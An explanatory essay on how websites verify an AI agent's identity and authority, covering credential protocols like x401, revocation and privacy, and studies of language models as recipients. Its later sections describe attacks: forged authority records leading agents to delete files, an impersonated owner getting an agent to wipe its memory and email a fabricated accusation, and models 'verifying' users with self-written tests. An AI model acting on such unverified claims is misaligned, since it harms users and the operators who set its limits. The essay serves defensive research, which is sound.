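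In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) say that a speaker has "standing" if its verified identity entitles it to make claims about the subject in question. For instance, the publisher of a software package has standing to describe its own package, but not to announce that a competitor has abandoned a rival one. A recipient can check standing without finding out whether the claim is true, because it only needs to know who is speaking, whom or what the claim is about, and who is responsible for that subject. For software packages, the registry already records who is responsible.

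Experiments by Louck and colleagues show that a valid signature does not give a publisher standing to make claims about a rival's project. They gave an AI agent 72 pairs of competing packages, in which one publisher's description falsely stated that the rival project had been frozen or was otherwise in trouble. The agent chose the lying publisher's package in all 72 cases when the description was unsigned and in 69 when it carried a valid signature. In half of its replies to the signed version, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Across thirteen other agents, the unsigned attack worked about half the time. A check on standing, used to decide which descriptions to alter, stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check cannot catch a publisher that lies about its own package, because that publisher has standing to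 describe it.

The airline therefore has to keep a separate list of accepted issuers for each type of claim. A bank would be on the list for account holders, and a government wallet would be on the list for names and dates of birth. Only Maria would be on the list for "I appointed this agent". A single list of "trusted issuers", as in the design by Xu and colleagues, could let an issuer that is reliable on one subject vouch for claims about another.

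Kech's example shows how easily a claim can go beyond what its issuer can vouch for. He writes that a hardware key cannot prove that an agent represents "a licensed importer in Rotterdam", and that the vLEI makes such proof possible. An LEI can identify the importer, but the recipient would also need a credential from the authority that grants import licences, which is the one that knows whether the firm still has one.

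Northbridge has standing to say which model it runs, so its claim "I run model M with its safeguards on" passes the standing check. The airline still has to find out whether the claim is true.

### One booking under x401

Websites have no common way to ask an agent for credentials of this kind. Proof's *x401*, a protocol that Proof published in June 2026 and has since revised, is an attempt to provide one. Suppose that the airline wants an accepted issuer to have verified the name of whoever is behind a booking. Under version 0.2.0, the exchange goes as follows:

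1. Northbridge's agent sends the booking.
2. The airline replies that it requires proof, and attaches a signed request that sets out which credential it wants and which issuers it accepts.
3. The agent passes the request, unchanged, to Maria's credential manager, which may be her browser, her phone or an online wallet.
4. The credential manager checks the airline's signature, finds a suitable credential and asks Maria whether to share it.
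5. If she agrees, it produces a result tied to the airline and to the nonce in the request.
6. The agent sends the booking again with the result attached.

The main part of the airline's request might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "x509_san_dns:airline.example",
  "expected_origins": ["https://airline.example"],
  "nonce": "uX7Vq3...",
  "dcql_query": { "credentials": [ {
    "id": "traveller",
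    "trusted_authorities": [
      { "type": "openid_federation",
        "values": ["https://id-trust.example"] } ],
    "claims": [
      { "path": ["credentialSubject", "name"] },
      { "path": ["credentialSubject", "assurance_level"],
        "values": ["VC-AL2", "VC-AL3"] } ]
  } ] }
}
```

The "trusted_authorities" field expresses step 4 of the inference in code. Here it names a federation, an organisation that keeps a list of approved issuers, so the airline relies on the federation to choose them. If Maria has no suitable credential, her agent can follow the address in this field to find an issuer that offers one.

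When the result arrives, the airline has to:

- work out which of its requests this result answers, and which rules apply;
- test the signatures;
- confirm that the credential manager made the result for this airline, and that the request came from a permitted web address;
- confirm that it issued the nonce, and that the nonce is recent;
- compare the contents with what it asked for;
- decide whether it accepts the issuer, and check that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not cancelled it;
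- identify the agent, if the airline has chosen to require this.

If the checks pass, the airline proceeds with the booking or asks for payment through a separate protocol. Otherwise it returns an error. The agent can also exchange the result for a short-lived token, valid for five minutes in Proof's example, so that Maria doesn't have to approve every step. This is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can use it.

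The airline now knows that an accepted issuer vouched for a person named Maria, and that her credential manager released her details for this request. It doesn't yet know whether she appointed Northbridge's agent or approved the €385 fare. In the first draft of Proof's *x401*, the agent composed the request to the wallet in its own name, which tied the proof to that agent. In the revised version, the airline composes the request, which ties the proof to the airline, and identifying the agent is optional.

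The revision protects Maria better against fraud. Suppose a swindler starts a booking, copies the airline's request and displays it on his own website as an "age check". If Maria approved it there, he could send the result to the airline and book in her name. A signed request prevents this because her browser detects that the swindler's site is not on the airline's list of permitted addresses. Unsigned requests, which x401 also allows, have no such list. The protection is also lost when an agent forwards the request to an online wallet that works without a browser, because there is no web address to check.

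The airline can identify the agent separately, for example by requiring a Web Bot Auth signature that covers the proof. Proof acknowledges that this still wouldn't show Maria delegated anything to the agent. It suggests adding a signed mandate, and lists as an open question how a person could let an agent prove her identity without being asked each time.

Proof's publicity piece *Introducing x401* makes the bigger claim that, by signing, the issuer asserts that a verified human is making the request and that the agent is operating within the scope she authorised. But an issuer that checked Maria's passport in March cannot vouch for what an agent does in November. The authorisation can come only from Maria, and the airline is the only party that can compare it with the booking.

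### A second company named Stripe

The security researcher Ian Carroll tested extended-validation certificates in 2017. Before issuing one, an authority had to confirm that the applicant was a registered company, and browsers displayed the company's name next to the web address. Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a certificate for it. The same name was available because US states keep separate company registers, and the well-known payments firm was registered in Delaware. The registration cost him $100 and the certificate $77, and the work took him less than an hour.

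Some versions of Apple's Safari browser showed only the company name, so a visitor to Carroll's site saw "Stripe, Inc" instead of the web address. The certificate was accurate, since Carroll's company was called Stripe, Inc and had the right to use that name, and the authority had checked the register. But a visitor who assumed that the name referred to the company she knew would have been mistaken. The authority later revoked the certificate, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names in the address bar.

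An LEI would do better in one respect, because two companies with the same name have different codes. An airline that has stored Northbridge's code can compare it with the one in a request. It would have to do so to be safe, because a second "Northbridge", lawfully registered in another country, could obtain its own LEI and vLEI, and every credential in the chain would be correct. Similarly, the airline has to go by the web address and not the name on a Signature Agent Card.

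### Signed caller ID

US telephone companies have vouched for their own customers for years. Fraudsters used to display any number on the recipient's phone. Since mid-2021, large phone companies have had to sign the caller's number under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, and the company where a call originates states how much it knows about the caller.

| Level | What the phone company states | What Northbridge might state about a booking |
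|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, who has the right to use this number | "We know this user, and the airline account is hers" |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether she may use this number | "We know this user, but can't tell whether the account is hers" |
| C (gateway) | It received the call from elsewhere and passed it on | "Another firm's agent sent us this request" |

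The levels concern the caller's right to use a number. A company that sells worthless car warranties from its own number qualifies for an A, so a high level doesn't mean the call is wanted.

The level can also be wrong, because the phone company chooses it. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them. The phone company Lingo Telecom signed the calls at level A. According to the Federal Communications Commission, it had not checked for itself whether the caller had a right to the number. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million.

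The signature did not protect the voters, and the A made other phone companies less likely to treat the calls as suspicious. But the signature recorded which company had vouched for the calls, and the authorities named the businesses involved just over two weeks later. An airline could use operators' statements in the same way, by recording who vouched for each disputed booking and no longer accepting the word of an operator with too many disputes.

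GLEIF recommends developing graded levels for an agent's authority, based on how carefully somebody verified the delegation, how precise its limits are and how recently anyone checked that it is still valid. It also wants to examine whether liability could depend on the level, as it does in card payments. The Lingo case suggests that liability is the more important part, because if Northbridge chooses its own level and loses nothing when that level is wrong, it will tend to choose the highest.

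### How old the answer may be

A credential can be correct when the issuer signs it and wrong a month later, for example if somebody steals Maria's phone. The issuer may also discover that an applicant's passport was forged. x401 requires the recipient to check whether a credential has been revoked, and that information has to come from the issuer, directly or indirectly. Zetrix, another company that implements x401, writes in its documentation that recipients can check credentials without contacting the issuer. This is true of the signature, but not necessarily of revocation.

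| Method | How old the answer may be | If the issuer is offline | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient asks the issuer each time | Seconds | There is no answer | Which credential somebody used, where and when |
| The recipient downloads a list of all cancelled credentials | Until its copy expires | The copy works until it expires | That the recipient fetched the list |
| The wallet attaches a recent signed confirmation | Until the confirmation expires | The confirmation works until it expires | That the wallet asked for one |
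| The issuer makes short-lived credentials and nobody checks their status | The credential's whole lifetime | Old credentials work until they expire, but wallets can't get new ones | When the wallet renews |

A downloaded list goes out of date, as a stored copy of Northbridge's key directory does, and reporting and publishing add further delays. Suppose a thief takes Maria's unlocked phone at 9.00, she reports it at 9.40, and the issuer publishes its next list at 10.00. An airline that downloads the list every hour, most recently at 9.59, will accept the credential until 10.59. Downloading the list more often would shorten only the delay after 10.00.

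Fetching fresh information for each check takes time and computing power. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the recipient has recent copies of the issuers' keys and cancellation records, but several seconds if it has to fetch everything anew. For 28 million consumer transactions a day, checking with stored copies would occupy less than one server, while fetching everything anew would require thousands. GLEIF concludes that checking on this scale is practical only with stored copies, which limits how fresh the information can be. Whoever runs the check, such as a bank or the airline, pays for the computing power.

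GLEIF also warns that for tiny payments between agents, the cost of verification may approach or exceed the payment. This seems too pessimistic for most current payments. GLEIF cites an average payment of $0.39 on one network, and at $10 a day for a server, five seconds of verification would cost about $0.0006. The cost would matter for payments of a fraction of a cent, but for larger ones the delay of several seconds is the more serious problem.

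GLEIF suggests that each system state how old an answer may be and who bears the loss if the answer is out of date. The age limit would depend on how fast the agent acts and whether the payment is reversible. For a refundable ticket three months ahead, the airline could accept yesterday's list and check again before departure. It would want a much newer answer for a flight that leaves in an hour.

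If the issuer doesn't respond, the airline can refuse the booking or go ahead without an answer. Browsers have mostly gone ahead when a certification authority's status server didn't respond, since a fault at one authority would otherwise make many websites unreachable. But an attacker who can block the query can use a revoked certificate. The airline could reduce the harm by refusing only expensive or immediate bookings while the issuer is offline.

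Issuers may hesitate to revoke credentials. In 2017, Estonia learned that a chip flaw in about 750,000 of its identity cards could let an attacker work out their private keys. It waited roughly two months to suspend the cards' certificates, because people used the cards for banking, prescriptions and public services and needed time to update them. During those weeks, a recipient who checked a certificate's status could not have learned that its key was at risk.

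### What the issuer and the airline learn about Maria

If the airline asks the issuer about Maria's credential at every booking, and her bank, her pharmacy and a dating site do the same, the issuer can build a record of which services she uses and when. Let's Encrypt cited this problem when it shut down its live status service in August 2025. It had been able to see from each query which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. If the recipient instead downloads a list covering many thousands of credentials, the issuer can't see which one the recipient looks up.

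Recipients can also track Maria without the issuer's help if she uses the same key everywhere, because the key lets them recognise her and match their records. The same is true of a personal key under Web Bot Auth.

Selective disclosure lets her show part of a credential and hide the rest. In a common method, the issuer doesn't sign her details directly. It adds a random value, called a salt, to each detail and signs the digests:

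```
d1 = digest(salt1, "name", "Maria")
d2 = digest(salt2, "birth date", "1988-04-12")
d3 = digest(salt3, "over 18", "yes")
signature covers: d1, d2, d3
```

To prove only that Maria is an adult, her wallet sends the three digests, the signature, salt3 and the words "over 18: yes". The recipient recomputes d3 and checks that the signature covers it. The other salts stop the recipient from guessing the hidden values, just as the randomness in an AP2 checkout stops Maria's wallet from guessing her flight. Without salt2, a computer could find her birth date by trying every date in the past century.

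The digests and the signature are still the same each time, so two sites can use them to link Maria's visits. To prevent this, the issuer can give her a batch of credentials with different keys and salts, and her wallet can use each one once. The sites then can't link her visits without help from the issuer, which still knows which credentials belong to the same batch. With a zero-knowledge proof, her wallet can prove that it holds a valid signature from an accepted issuer on a credential that includes "over 18: yes", without showing the signature, the key or the digests. Even the issuer can't tell from the proof which credential she used.

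Revocation complicates this. The recipient needs the credential's position in a list of cancelled ones to look it up, and that position is another serial number. So her wallet must also prove in zero knowledge that the issuer has not cancelled the credential, or use one that expires so soon that nobody needs to check.

Help Net Security reports that Proof's own identity product offers both selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs, but x401 requires neither. A site should ask for only what it needs, though the protocol doesn't stop it from asking for more. An optional field lets a site state in advance that it will also require payment, so Maria can decide whether she's willing to pay before she reveals her identity.

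These methods can't hide what the recipient needs to know. The airline has to put Maria's name on the ticket, so she gains little privacy there beyond withholding her address or document number. She gains much more at a site that only needs to know she is an adult.

### One human, no name

Some sites don't need to know anything about Maria except that she is a person and hasn't already been there under another name. If the airline offers one €19 promotional fare per customer, a single trader could buy every seat by sending ten thousand agents, each with its own account. In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for such cases. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and Maria can use hers at different sites without letting the sites or the issuer connect her visits.

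One way to build this is for Maria's wallet to hold a secret number and compute a pseudonym for each site:

pseudonym = digest(secret, site's address)

A zero-knowledge proof shows that Maria's secret belongs to a valid credential. She gets the same pseudonym every time she or one of her agents visits the airline, so she can buy only one promotional seat. At the hotel she has a different pseudonym, and nobody can connect the two without her secret. x401 lists personhood as one of the claims a site could ask for.

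The credential shows only that a human once enrolled. She may not be present or know what the agent is doing, and she can sell the credential or rent it out. If the promotional fare saves €50 and people will rent out their credentials for €5, the trader can still profit from buying the seats. The issuer can make renting harder by requiring a fingerprint or face scan at every use, but then Maria's agent can't work while she sleeps.

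The limit of one per person holds only within one issuer. If the airline accepts five issuers that don't compare their records, Maria can enrol with all five and buy five seats. If there is only one issuer, anyone it rejects, or whose credential it cancels, could lose access to every site that requires that credential. People without identity documents would be among the first to suffer. Biometric enrolment avoids the need for documents but raises other concerns. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, a project that scans people's irises to establish that they are unique, to stop collecting data in the country.

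Sites that now admit anonymous visitors might also start requiring a personhood credential just because it exists. People without one would then lose access, even if the system never revealed anyone's name.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to find the human responsible for an agent, and personhood credentials also make this harder. An airline defrauded by someone using a pseudonym can block that pseudonym but doesn't know whom to sue. The issuer could keep a way to reveal the holder's name under a court order, but Maria would then have to trust the issuer not to reveal hers without one. The credentials are therefore better suited to enforcing per-person limits, as with the promotional fare, than to purchases that may end in a dispute.

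### Government schemes

Each EU country must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which is free and voluntary for individuals. About a year later, firms in transport, banking and several other sectors must accept it if they are required to use strong authentication. Recipients must register and state which data they intend to request, and issuers may not track where people use their credentials. Such a wallet would give the airline a good source for Maria's name. But it identifies people, and as with x401, proof that Maria shared her name is not a delegation to Northbridge.

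The European Commission proposed a similar wallet for businesses in November 2025. GLEIF notes that the EU framework recognises the LEI as an optional part of a company's identity data. GLEIF also urges governments to plan for agents that deal with one another across borders, and for business wallets that can carry chains of delegated authority.

China and Estonia plan to give AI agents their own identities. China's first national standard for connecting agents includes a unified system for managing their identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Estonia announced its plan earlier.

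The airline could rely on a state-issued identity for Northbridge's agent only for facts the issuing authority had checked. A government is an authority on which companies exist and who directs them, so it could reliably record that Northbridge is responsible for the agent. It would know no more than anyone else about the agent's current system prompt unless it inspected the software. An airline in another country would also have to decide whether to accept that government's register, and how to find out when an entry had changed.

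## When the recipient is itself a language model

So far, the airline's booking system has been ordinary software, which reads the fare from one field and the signature from another. Suppose the airline now puts a language model in front of it to handle messages from customers and their agents. This service agent can look up bookings and call tools, which are functions in the airline's systems that change a flight or pay a refund.

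The service agent receives the airline's system prompt, notes from earlier conversations, tool results and the incoming message as one sequence of text, with labels marking where each part begins. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that an outsider can't change the labels the host assigns, but can write any claim of authority inside their own text. A booking system ignores "the operations desk has approved this refund" because it has no field for it, whereas a language model processes the sentence along with the rest. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, write that training optimises models to infer roles, relationships and authority from language. A model therefore has to interpret "I am the administrator" even when it can't check the claim.

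### Believing a claim, acting on it and granting access

Suppose a stranger tells an airline's service agent that he is Maria and wants a refund. The model may write "Thank you, Maria, I have confirmed your identity." It may also call the refund tool, with or without writing anything about who is asking, and the refund software may then pay or refuse. The airline loses money only if the software pays, so an experiment that records only what a model writes can't show whether the airline would have lost money.

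In one of Leong's tests, three models received a correctly signed record containing a request to delete files, although nobody had issued a permission to delete anything. The models tried to delete files in 105 of 150 trials, and the software around them blocked every attempt.

### A display name in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose decisions took effect with little to stop them. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of agents that ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to files, tools and messaging. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an account on the chat platform Discord, and the set-up did not restrict which tools it could use.

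In their eighth case, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID was still the researcher's and refused again.

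The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as Chris because of the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, it prepared to shut down its system and deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it dealt with. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same impersonation to make Ash email all its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

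Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions. If that would work, Ash could already see the sender's user ID in the new channel but lacked the right value to compare it with. In the first channel, the conversation happened to include one.

Both successful impersonations were against the same agent, Ash. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before and failed, so these results show that the attack can work but not how often it does. In another test in the study, a researcher sent an agent more than 14 variations of text made to look like official system commands. The agent refused them all, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". The impersonations used a familiar name in ordinary conversation, and they differ from the imitation commands in too many other respects for a clean comparison.

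### A test that the model sets and marks itself

Abbas and Xu studied what happens when a model correctly says it can't verify a person and the person asks it to find a way. They told five models that the user had helped develop them, and all five declined to accept the claim. They then asked the models for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user, submitted answers prepared from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and asked for a verdict.

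| Model | The test | Verdict | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify | None |
| ChatGPT | Wrote one, but said it could show only knowledge | Cannot verify | None |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and marked one | Verified | Said there was none |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and marked one | Verified | Said there was none |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and marked one | Accepted the developer | Claimed to see hidden settings, but refused to reveal secrets |

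Abbas and Xu call the last three results conversational false authentication, meaning that a model accepts a privileged identity without a trusted signal to support it. Some of the questions were about supposedly secret details, such as undisclosed training data, but the models had no records to check the answers against, so they could judge only whether an answer sounded like something a developer would know. Harder questions wouldn't have helped, because a good answer doesn't show who gave it.

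An airline that asks a caller for Maria's booking reference avoids this mistake because it compares the answer with a stored value. Its service agent would repeat the mistake if it invented a question about Lisbon that "only Maria" could answer and then decided that the answer was convincing.

Abbas and Xu report one outcome for each of five models and do not say how many times they ran the procedure. They say they compared how the procedure ended, not how difficult the questions were. They also observed no tool use. For Qwen and Mistral, the evidence that access did not change is the models' own answers that the verdict brought no new privileges, which is weaker evidence than a refused request. Llama refused actual requests for server names, passwords and similar information. Abbas and Xu treat Llama's claims to see its own hidden settings as unsupported, and some of those claims did not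 match the computer it was running on.

Abbas and Xu worry most about what an application might do with the verdict. Suppose the airline's service agent saves a summary after each conversation, and one summary contains "caller: Maria, status: verified". The next week, the model reads this in its notes, where it looks like an established fact, although the model itself was the only issuer. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but one careless design decision would be enough to cause it.

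### Does the authority wording cause the failure?

Leong's experiments are much larger. In the main one, an agent managed files and had a tool to delete them. Its memory contained a genuine record with an instruction to preserve a folder and a forged record, presented as an official notice, with an instruction to delete it. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong tested a single forged record on 46 model endpoints (models accessed under a particular name through a particular service) and obtained results for 45, with at least 150 trials in each condition.

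GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial. No Anthropic model did so in more than 2,400 trials with an explicit false claim of authority. One possible explanation is that official language is enough to make some models comply but not others.

The comparison conditions make this hard to maintain. When Leong removed the claim of authority from the deletion record, GPT-5.1 still broke the preservation rule by calling the tool in 36% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62% and GPT-4.1-nano in 82%. Only GPT-4.1-mini went from 0% without the claim to 100% with it.

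In a later test with ten endpoints and no preservation record, the memory held a casual request from a colleague who gave a reason but claimed no rank. Each endpoint carried out the request in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them, including both Claude models, followed it more often than they followed a forged official record. Deleting the files broke no rule in this test, so Leong interprets the result as a readiness to act on unverified notes, not as a failure to resolve a conflict.

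With GPT-5.5, official language seemed to have the opposite effect. The model never deleted anything in 119 trials with the full authority wording, but it did in 84% of 150 trials with a calm request that claimed no authority. Zero deletions under one wording are therefore poor evidence of safety under another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero in the main experiment, called the tool in 69.3% of trials when Leong presented the instruction less conspicuously.

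False authority did matter in one carefully matched test. The system prompt now allowed the agent only to read files, and the user asked for a deletion every time. Leong varied only the record in memory:

| Record in memory | Trials with a deletion call |
|---|---|
| A claim that the agent's permissions had temporarily increased | 53 of 150 |
| A practical reason for the deletion, of equal length | 0 of 150 |
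| An instruction not to delete | 0 of 150 |
| No record | 0 of 150 |

GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 calls, GPT-5.1 made three and GPT-5.5 made none. Here a rule forbade the call, and one model broke it when falsely told that the rule no longer applied, but not when given a good reason. So the authority wording isn't needed to make a model act on unverified text when no rule forbids the action, but it can matter a great deal when one does. The second case is more relevant to the airline, because its service agent will have rules about refunds and callers will want exceptions.

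How common the failure appears also depends on what counts as one. Leong sent 50 differently worded false claims to 29 endpoints, for 14,294 valid trials. Counting only calls that named the protected folder, the average rate was 1.21%. It was 12.9% with calls that would have deleted a larger folder containing it, and 20.2% with every deletion call. Leong fixed the first rule in advance and chose the second after seeing the data. The second is nevertheless closer to what the folder's owner would care about, since deleting the larger folder destroys the protected one too. (No files were at risk, because the tool was simulated.)

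#### Stated doubt

A model that voices suspicion can't be relied on to stop, and one that is about to make a mistake doesn't always sound confident. An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery in nearly every trial and deleted the files anyway. Leong has withdrawn this claim. The recognition score came from a keyword search, and most of the matches were denials, such as a statement that nothing suggested a fabricated claim. When Leong repeated the test and had two other models read the replies, there was no reply that both marked as calling the record fabricated.

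In a new run, ten endpoints received instructions to examine their records before acting. They deleted in 509 trials, and both judges found that the reply also expressed doubt in only 25 of these. The wording of the instruction largely determined whether the endpoints expressed doubt or deleted. With one version, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted in six, but with another it always deleted and never expressed doubt.

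Suspicion wasn't always a response to the forgery either. Given the first version of the instruction and a harmless maintenance note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion in all 150 trials. If an airline's agent is suspicious of every message, its suspicion doesn't help the airline tell which ones are forged.

Leong is an independent researcher who worked alone, reached most of the models through an institutional gateway, and couldn't confirm which version answered. The judges were also models, and the data are not public. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, and some endpoints gave very different results from one month to the next, so the contrast between conditions is more informative than any single percentage.

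### Which sub-agent gets the work

A model also acts on identity when it divides a job among other agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation called TRUSTFORK. The agent in charge, called the orchestrator, has four sub-agents and sees a label for each. The label may give the sub-agent's model, its tier (top-range or economy) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. One sub-agent has a private instruction that makes it risky, such as an instruction to follow a malicious web page. The other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so harm occurs only if it gives the work to a sub-agent.

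The benchmark has 1,890 tasks. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, which combined eight orchestrators with three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and sub-agents), and obtained 27,826 valid runs. In the following comparison, the orchestrator saw either true or reversed statements about which sub-agents belonged to its own family:

| What happened | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
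|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky sub-agent received some of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The effect shrinks as the job proceeds, from a near tripling at the start to seven percentage points at the end. Some of the effect could come from the models rather than the labels, because in Mao and colleagues' worked examples, the set of models behind the labels changed along with the labels.

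When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average across the 16 systems. Under the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 100%. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a "same-family" correction, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. Mao and colleagues use "same-family" elsewhere to mean the orchestrator's own family.

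An attacker can forge such labels, for instance on an Agent Card. Mao and colleagues tested attestation, in which somebody vouches for the label, with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. With attestation, the end-of-task harm score (higher is worse) rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one harness and from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and barely changed in the third. They explain that attestation keeps the label and makes it more credible. The label was true, but it described which model the sub-agent was, and the risk came from the instruction the sub-agent received. Similarly, the agent that Louck and colleagues tested often cited a valid signature as a reason to believe a false claim.

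Hiding the labels altogether worked better on most measures, improving results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure. But the final harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two. An orchestrator that can't see the labels can still choose the wrong sub-agent for other reasons.

### What developers tell their models

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If text in a user's message is presented as coming from the business that deployed Claude, Claude should trust it no more than it trusts the user, unless something confirms the source. Claude can be less wary if the text is only a request to be more careful, since a false request for caution usually does little damage.

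The constitution applies the same roles to people and to software. If Northbridge's agent writes to the airline's service agent where customers write, it counts as a user and gets roughly the trust due to an adult member of the public. Instructions from a document, or from an agent with no such role, count as information, not orders. If an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, the message counts only as a report that somebody approved. Lampson and colleagues drew the same distinction for quotation.

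The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool results have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. The same applies to another agent's reply if it reaches the model as a tool result.

Both documents rightly tell a model to go by the channel, not by what the text in that channel claims. But they describe how the companies want their models to behave, and training achieves this only in part. The zeros for Anthropic's models in Leong's main experiment fit the constitution's rule, but the company's models also carried out the casual request in memory, and one deleted files when the instruction was less conspicuous. The airline also can't tell from a published rule how well the model it bought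 follows that rule.

### Checking the caller in ordinary code

The alternative is to take the question away from the model. Ordinary code in front of the service agent checks the signature, the delegation token and the mandate, and gives the model a short record of the results. When the model calls a tool, code behind it compares the call with the same record. For the message from Northbridge's agent, this might look as follows:

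| Sentence in the message | What the code tells the model | What the code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| "Northbridge runs me" | Valid signature from northbridge.example | Only operators with an agreement can book |
| "I act for Maria" | Valid token for Maria's account until 11.00 | Tools open no other customer's booking |
| "I may spend up to €400" | Limit of €400, flights to Lisbon | The payment tool refuses €401 |
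| "Maria approved this €385 fare" | Mandate signed with Northbridge's key, not Maria's | The airline asks Maria to confirm |
| "I run model M with its safeguards on" | Not checked | Nothing depends on it |

The last column provides most of the protection. If the model misreads the record, or a caller convinces it that the limit is €4,000, the payment tool still rejects the payment. Abbas and Xu want each entry about a person's role to include its value, its issuer, the strength of the check and an expiry date. They also want the application to prevent text from the user or the model from creating or upgrading an entry. A summary containing "status: verified" would then have no effect, because the code doesn't read summaries.

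Leong built a prototype of this kind and ran it in 1,350 trials with three models. The code rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned before they reached a model. In the other trials, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and none succeeded. In 34 of these attempts, the path lay inside the folder but led through a link to somewhere else. An older version of the check, based only on the text of the path, would have allowed all 34. Code can be wrong too, but once someone fixes a mistake like this, the check gives the right answer whatever the message says.

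With the checks in place, the models still completed 120 of 150 legitimate deletions, and 144 after Leong raised an output length limit that had been cutting off one model. Leong calls this a test of whether the code works as designed. It doesn't measure how well the prototype would resist an attacker who studied it for gaps.

### The text beside the verified field

The service agent still has to read what the caller wrote to help with unusual requests, and a verified field doesn't stop it from acting on the unverified text. In an earlier test, Leong put a signed statement of permissions into the system prompt and told the models that high-risk actions required it. With a forged record in memory, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 still attempted the forbidden action in 99.4% to 100% of trials, and only the code behind the tool blocked it.

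That code can't help when the permission covers the unwanted action. In 42 of the sandbox trials, the software held a valid permission to delete files in one folder, and a correctly signed record contained a request for a deletion there that nobody with authority wanted. The deletion went through in 31 of them. Every check was correct, because the signature was genuine and the permission covered the folder. The airline faces the same problem if Maria's token allows changes to her booking and text in the conversation leads the service agent to move her flight to the wrong day.

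The airline can reduce the risk by showing the model less of what the caller sends. Leong tested 37 models on prepared conversations and found that replacing unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed cut the average rate of unwanted privileged actions from 45.2% to 2.5%. A few models still took the action without the attack text, apparently prompted by the harmless messages around it. For a standard booking, the airline could pass on only the destination, the dates and the fare. It can't do this with a complaint about a lost suitcase, because the model needs the caller's own account.

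Code behind the tools also doesn't control what the service agent writes. If Maria's itinerary is already in the model's context, a stranger who persuades the model that he is her husband can get her hotel address in a reply, without any tool call that the code could refuse. The airline therefore has to load a customer's details only after the code has accepted a credential for that customer.

The results with attested labels suggest caution about what the record includes. An accurate label such as "Valid signature from northbridge.example" may lead a model to treat the caller as more reliable in general, even though the signature doesn't show whether the request is wise. If the payment tool enforces the limit anyway, the service agent may not need to know the operator's name.

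### "I am a nurse"

Some claims affect what the answer should be but come with no proof that the recipient can check. Suppose a caller tells a chatbot that she is a nurse and asks for the largest safe dose of a painkiller. The body that registers nurses could in principle issue a credential confirming her claim, but she is unlikely to have one that the chatbot's software accepts. If the software passed only verified facts to the model, it would drop her claim, and she would get the answer meant for someone with no training. If the chatbot refused everyone who couldn't prove their profession, it would probably turn away mostly honest people.

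How the chatbot should respond depends on what happens if she is lying. If the dose is printed on the leaflet in the packet, the chatbot can tell anyone, and her job affects only how technical the answer should be. If the answer would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the chatbot shouldn't give it on the basis of an unsupported claim. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar approach to a user who asks about maximum doses. Claude may give more latitude if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people also pose as doctors to get round its limits. Claude must still judge what counts as good evidence, and Qwen and Mistral got that kind of judgement wrong when they marked their own tests.

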